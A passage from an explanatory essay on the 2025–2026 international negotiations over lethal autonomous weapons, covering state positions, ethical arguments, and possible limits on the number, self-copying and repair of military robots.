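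The first addition would leave the example's 1,000 ground robots with few targets, because machine guns are mainly useful against people. The army could still keep all of them, and soldiers could fire the robots' guns by radio.

The campaign Stop Killer Robots similarly wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, ready to negotiate based on the experts' text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven of the treaty's supporters (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed such negotiations before the November conference.

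The main governments set out their positions at a preparatory meeting in September. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records them:

- Austria said that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing. It wanted a protocol that draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons.
- Russia saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and said that each state should choose its own forms of human control.
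- The United States wanted more work on how existing law applies and on when a modified weapon needs a new review. It suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice.
- China supported developing rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say what the rules should prohibit.

India warned against stigmatizing new technology or impeding legitimate research. Türkiye had gone further in the experts' last session by opposing any step toward a binding instrument. According to the United Nations transcript, it also said that the text should not require states to share source code or training data. If other states took the same view, inspectors would have trouble checking any limit that depended on a robot's software.

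### Civilians and precision

The ICRC finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapon would have to recognize civilians and soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Objects can be difficult too. A tank is a military object whoever is inside, but a civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops and stops being one after they get off and it returns to its route. A better camera would recognize the bus more reliably, but it wouldn't show whether the army was still using it.

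Under the ICRC's restriction, an autonomous weapon could attack a damaged enemy robot but not the civilian garage where mechanics were fixing it, because the garage is a military target only through its use.

By contrast, a 2018 American working paper argued that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians by helping weapons strike more accurately. Russia also told the September meeting that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Ronald Arkin argues that a robot need not fire in panic or to save its own life, which led him to design the ethical governor. His argument is serious because frightened soldiers do kill civilians, but it depends on what machines may become able to do. No known published trial shows a robot following the law of war better than soldiers do in combat.

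Much of the gain in accuracy would also be possible with a person in charge, because the same sensors could warn an operator that a target is probably a civilian. Autonomy has a further benefit when jamming cuts the radio link or when an attack comes too fast for a person to respond, which is why navies accepted it early for defense against missiles.

### Who answers for a mistake

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. He reasoned that the programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch has also argued for years that a criminal conviction normally requires proof of intent or recklessness, and that a commander who sent out an approved robot may have shown neither.

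Opponents of new law reply that states and people remain responsible whatever weapon they use. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS takes the same position and would have states train operators, keep weapons under a responsible chain of command and investigate possible violations. Commanders would then have less excuse for not understanding the weapon. An unforeseeable error would still not be a crime, but that is also true when a guided missile malfunctions, and the state can owe compensation in either case.

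Self-copying would make it harder to find out who was responsible for a robot's actions. If a robot built by another robot killed a family, investigators would have to determine whether the fault was in the original blueprint, the copying or the parts. The draft has no rule about keeping records of the blueprint, the copying or the parts.

### Dignity

Some critics would object even to a robot that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not hold the power of life and death over people. On this view, a person is entitled to have another human being consider whether to kill them, and a machine that matches a body to a target profile cannot consider that question.

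Critics of this argument point out that an artillery crew shelling a distant trench does not consider its victims one by one either, which weakens the claim that autonomous killing is uniquely degrading. But somebody still decided to shell that trench, while an operator who sends out an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will attack. Better software cannot settle how much that difference matters, because that is a moral question. The original argument also hardly applies to robots that attack only other robots, however many there are.

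### Soldiers' lives and the risk of war

Armies want robots mainly because losing one is better than losing a soldier. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that a commander who can achieve a just aim without exposing soldiers to unnecessary risk has a moral duty to do so. But he was writing about remotely piloted aircraft, so his argument supports autonomy only where remote control would fail or require too many operators near the front.

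Opponents fear that governments will go to war more readily if few of their own soldiers die. They also fear accidents. Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued in 2017 that two autonomous forces could react to each other faster than people could intervene, turning a false alarm into a battle. In a wargame that RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, though a single game is weak evidence. Defenders reply that a commander can let a robot hold fire even if it may be destroyed, which may give people time to think. That would help if the robot were programmed to wait, but a force that expected the enemy to strike first would have reason to program it to fire sooner.

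Of these arguments, escalation gives the most support to limits on numbers and reproduction, because a treaty could settle every question about civilians and accountability and still leave two large robot armies facing each other.

### What happened in 2026

The CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. At the previous review conference, in 2021, most states wanted to negotiate new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for stopping them. The conference agreed only to ten more days of discussion.

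In 2023 the parties gave the expert group a mandate to formulate, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). They chose this wording to avoid the dispute, so that opponents of a treaty could work on the content without accepting that it would become law. The group met formally for 30 days over three years.

In the last week, the chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing to reach consensus. According to the automatic transcript for 3 September in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He added that the subject could return in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. The group adopted its report the next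 day, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, describes it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. In a resolution from its previous session, the Assembly had asked the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly can pass such resolutions by majority vote, but they do not bind states.

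The CCW review conference ended on 21 November. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate" in the new mandate, and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference replaced it with "develop". The experts now have two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

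The change of word matters less than the consensus rule, which will let any party that dislikes a binding protocol block it again in 2028. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider new protocols. But that conference would probably also work by consensus, as CCW meetings do.

Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as states did to ban antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. They could adopt stronger rules without the consent of the United States or Russia, but neither country would have to obey them. A ban on weapons that target people might still be worth having, because it could discourage manufacturers and shame users. A cap would be worth much less, since few states would limit their own robots while a rival could build as many as it liked.

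### A limit on engagements is not a limit on robots

The December 2025 draft is the most detailed guide to the limits under negotiation. It would have states restrict an operation's scale, including its types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the draft that delegates discussed in the final week included the same restrictions. The adopted report still requires control and human judgment and names measures to support them, but perhaps in less detail. Panama later regretted that the report lacked some practical guidance on applying them.

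If a rule allowed each robot in the example three attacks per mission, a force of 1,000 could make 3,000 attacks and a force of 10,000 could make 30,000, and both would comply. If a robot copied itself during the mission, the copy could make three more attacks, unless the commander had set a limit for the whole operation. The next table gives other invented rules of the kinds in the draft.

| Restriction | Example of a rule | What an army could still do |
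|---|---|---|
| Types of targets | Attack only tanks | Send any number of robots after tanks |
| Duration | Stop after six hours | Change the batteries and start a new mission |
| Area | Stay within a 5-kilometer stretch of front | Put more robots in the same area |
| Changes by the machine | Add no new target types without human approval | Build exact copies with the same target list |
| Deactivation | Stop on command | Build more robots, if each can be stopped |

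The December draft restricted quantity only in an exception to its rule on manufacturing. The exception would have let states keep autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, but only for training and developing countermeasures, and only "in the minimum quantity necessary". It would not have limited the number of robots an army could lawfully use. The exception apparently disappeared with the rest of the manufacturing paragraph.

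The draft does not mention reproduction or repair. Its two most relevant provisions cover changes to a weapon. Under the first, a weapon should not be able to alter its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during an operation. Under the second, states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks targets. A robot that copied itself exactly would satisfy both. A copying error that changed the target list would violate the first, and fitting a different camera during a repair might require a review under the second.

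Even these provisions were weakened. After the adoption, France said that the missing elements needing more discussion included limits on a system changing its own mission parameters and legal reviews of modified systems. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye had stated its view that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters that a person has already approved, including to protect itself. Türkiye did not mention repair, but an army could argue that self-repair is a form of self-protection.

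### China's five criteria

China came closer than other major powers to describing a machine that develops in ways its owner did not plan. In a 2018 position paper submitted to the expert group, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: lethality, autonomy without human control throughout the task, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect, and evolution. It defined evolution as a device learning from its surroundings and expanding its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations. In 2022, China used much the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and suggested regulating the others.

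Reproduction alone does not count as evolution in this sense. The robots at the forward depot make copies on the army's instructions, and the copies have no new abilities. A robot that learned on its own to build others would meet the criterion. Impossibility of termination would cover a population of robots that nobody could switch off, but an engineer could avoid that criterion by adding an off switch.

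If a weapon must have all five characteristics, China's definition covers almost nothing an army would want, because commanders have little use for a weapon they cannot stop. In its 2021 list of states that sought new law, Human Rights Watch also noted that China wanted a ban "on use only", which would let a state build and store even the unacceptable weapons.

### American policy

The United States has no general ban on autonomous weapons. The latest public version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, from January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive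 the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive calls for weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or to stop or get further instructions. It also requires new tests when a weapon's operation changes, including through machine learning. These rules resemble the limits discussed in Geneva, which also set no maximum number of weapons. The directive's rules do not ban reproduction or limit repair in wartime.

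A directive is easier to change than a treaty because the Pentagon can rewrite it without another country's agreement. The Pentagon must notify Congress of changes within 30 days, but Congress does not have to vote on them. The directive still influences what American companies design, since a weapon that fails the review should not reach the troops.

### Where a cap could go

A cap would fit awkwardly in a CCW protocol. The convention's full title refers to restrictions on the *use* of weapons, and its protocol on blinding lasers prohibits their use and transfer but not their manufacture. The convention has no inspectors to count robots. The parties would also have to agree on numbers for 128 states with very different armies, and any of them could refuse.

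A cap would fit better in a separate arms-limitation treaty among a few rivals, as the naval powers and the parties to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe found. Its drafters could borrow the experts' characterization of an autonomous weapon, but would need to check how well it works as a rule for counting weapons. On 4 September the chair explained that the text distinguishes between a class of targets, from which the weapon chooses, and a specific group that military personnel have picked out, such as a particular formation. A munition that can attack only a formation an officer has identified may therefore fall outside the characterization, in which case the cap would not limit how many a state could own. Altmann's ceilings, which cover all armed uncrewed vehicles, would avoid this problem.

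A government could cap its number of military robots immediately, but it has little reason to accept a limit that its rivals do not share. Budgets already limit most armies, but those limits disappear quickly in a war.

### Where a ban on reproduction could go

Some self-copying weapons may already be unlawful. The December draft prohibits using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The ICRC traces this rule to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. A robot that foraged for materials and multiplied without control would probably break the rule, but the depot robots would not, because they stop when the crates run out.

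A protocol would need an explicit rule to cover self-replicating weapons, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that can make working copies of themselves without people. Such a ban would come before armies depended on the weapon, as the ban on blinding lasers did. But the experts have just dropped a paragraph on manufacturing, and India and Türkiye would want assurances that a new one would not restrict civilian research. The humanitarian case is also weaker than it was for lasers, because a robot built by another robot injures people in the same ways as one built in a factory.

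The danger of a sudden build-up is a better reason for the ban. On that basis, the ban belongs in an arms-limitation treaty, where it could support a cap by removing one way to exceed it quickly.

Governments could also act alone. In 2013, Heyns asked states to declare national moratoria on producing, assembling and using lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on an international framework. A moratorium limited to self-copying weapons would restrict states much less. The Pentagon, for example, could require senior approval for any project in which machines build armed machines without human involvement. Other states could not rely on this rule for long, but they could copy it, and it would alert officials early when someone proposed such a weapon.

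### Where a limit on repair could go

The CCW suits a limit on repair in one respect, because the law of war applies during combat, when the limit would have to work. But the convention exists to reduce suffering, and keeping a robot in the workshop does not by itself protect civilians. A supply robot that returns to service may save the wounded. An arms-limitation treaty could restrict repair to stop forces from recovering too quickly, but the states in it would have to keep cooperating while at war with each other.

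A narrower rule could fit both the CCW and national policy. If a repair changed how a robot identifies targets, the army would have to test the robot before sending it back to fight. A mechanic could replace a burned-out motor and return the robot the same day, but if the mechanic fitted a different model of camera, someone would have to check that the robot could still tell a tank from a bus. The United States has already said that the experts should discuss when modified weapons need review.
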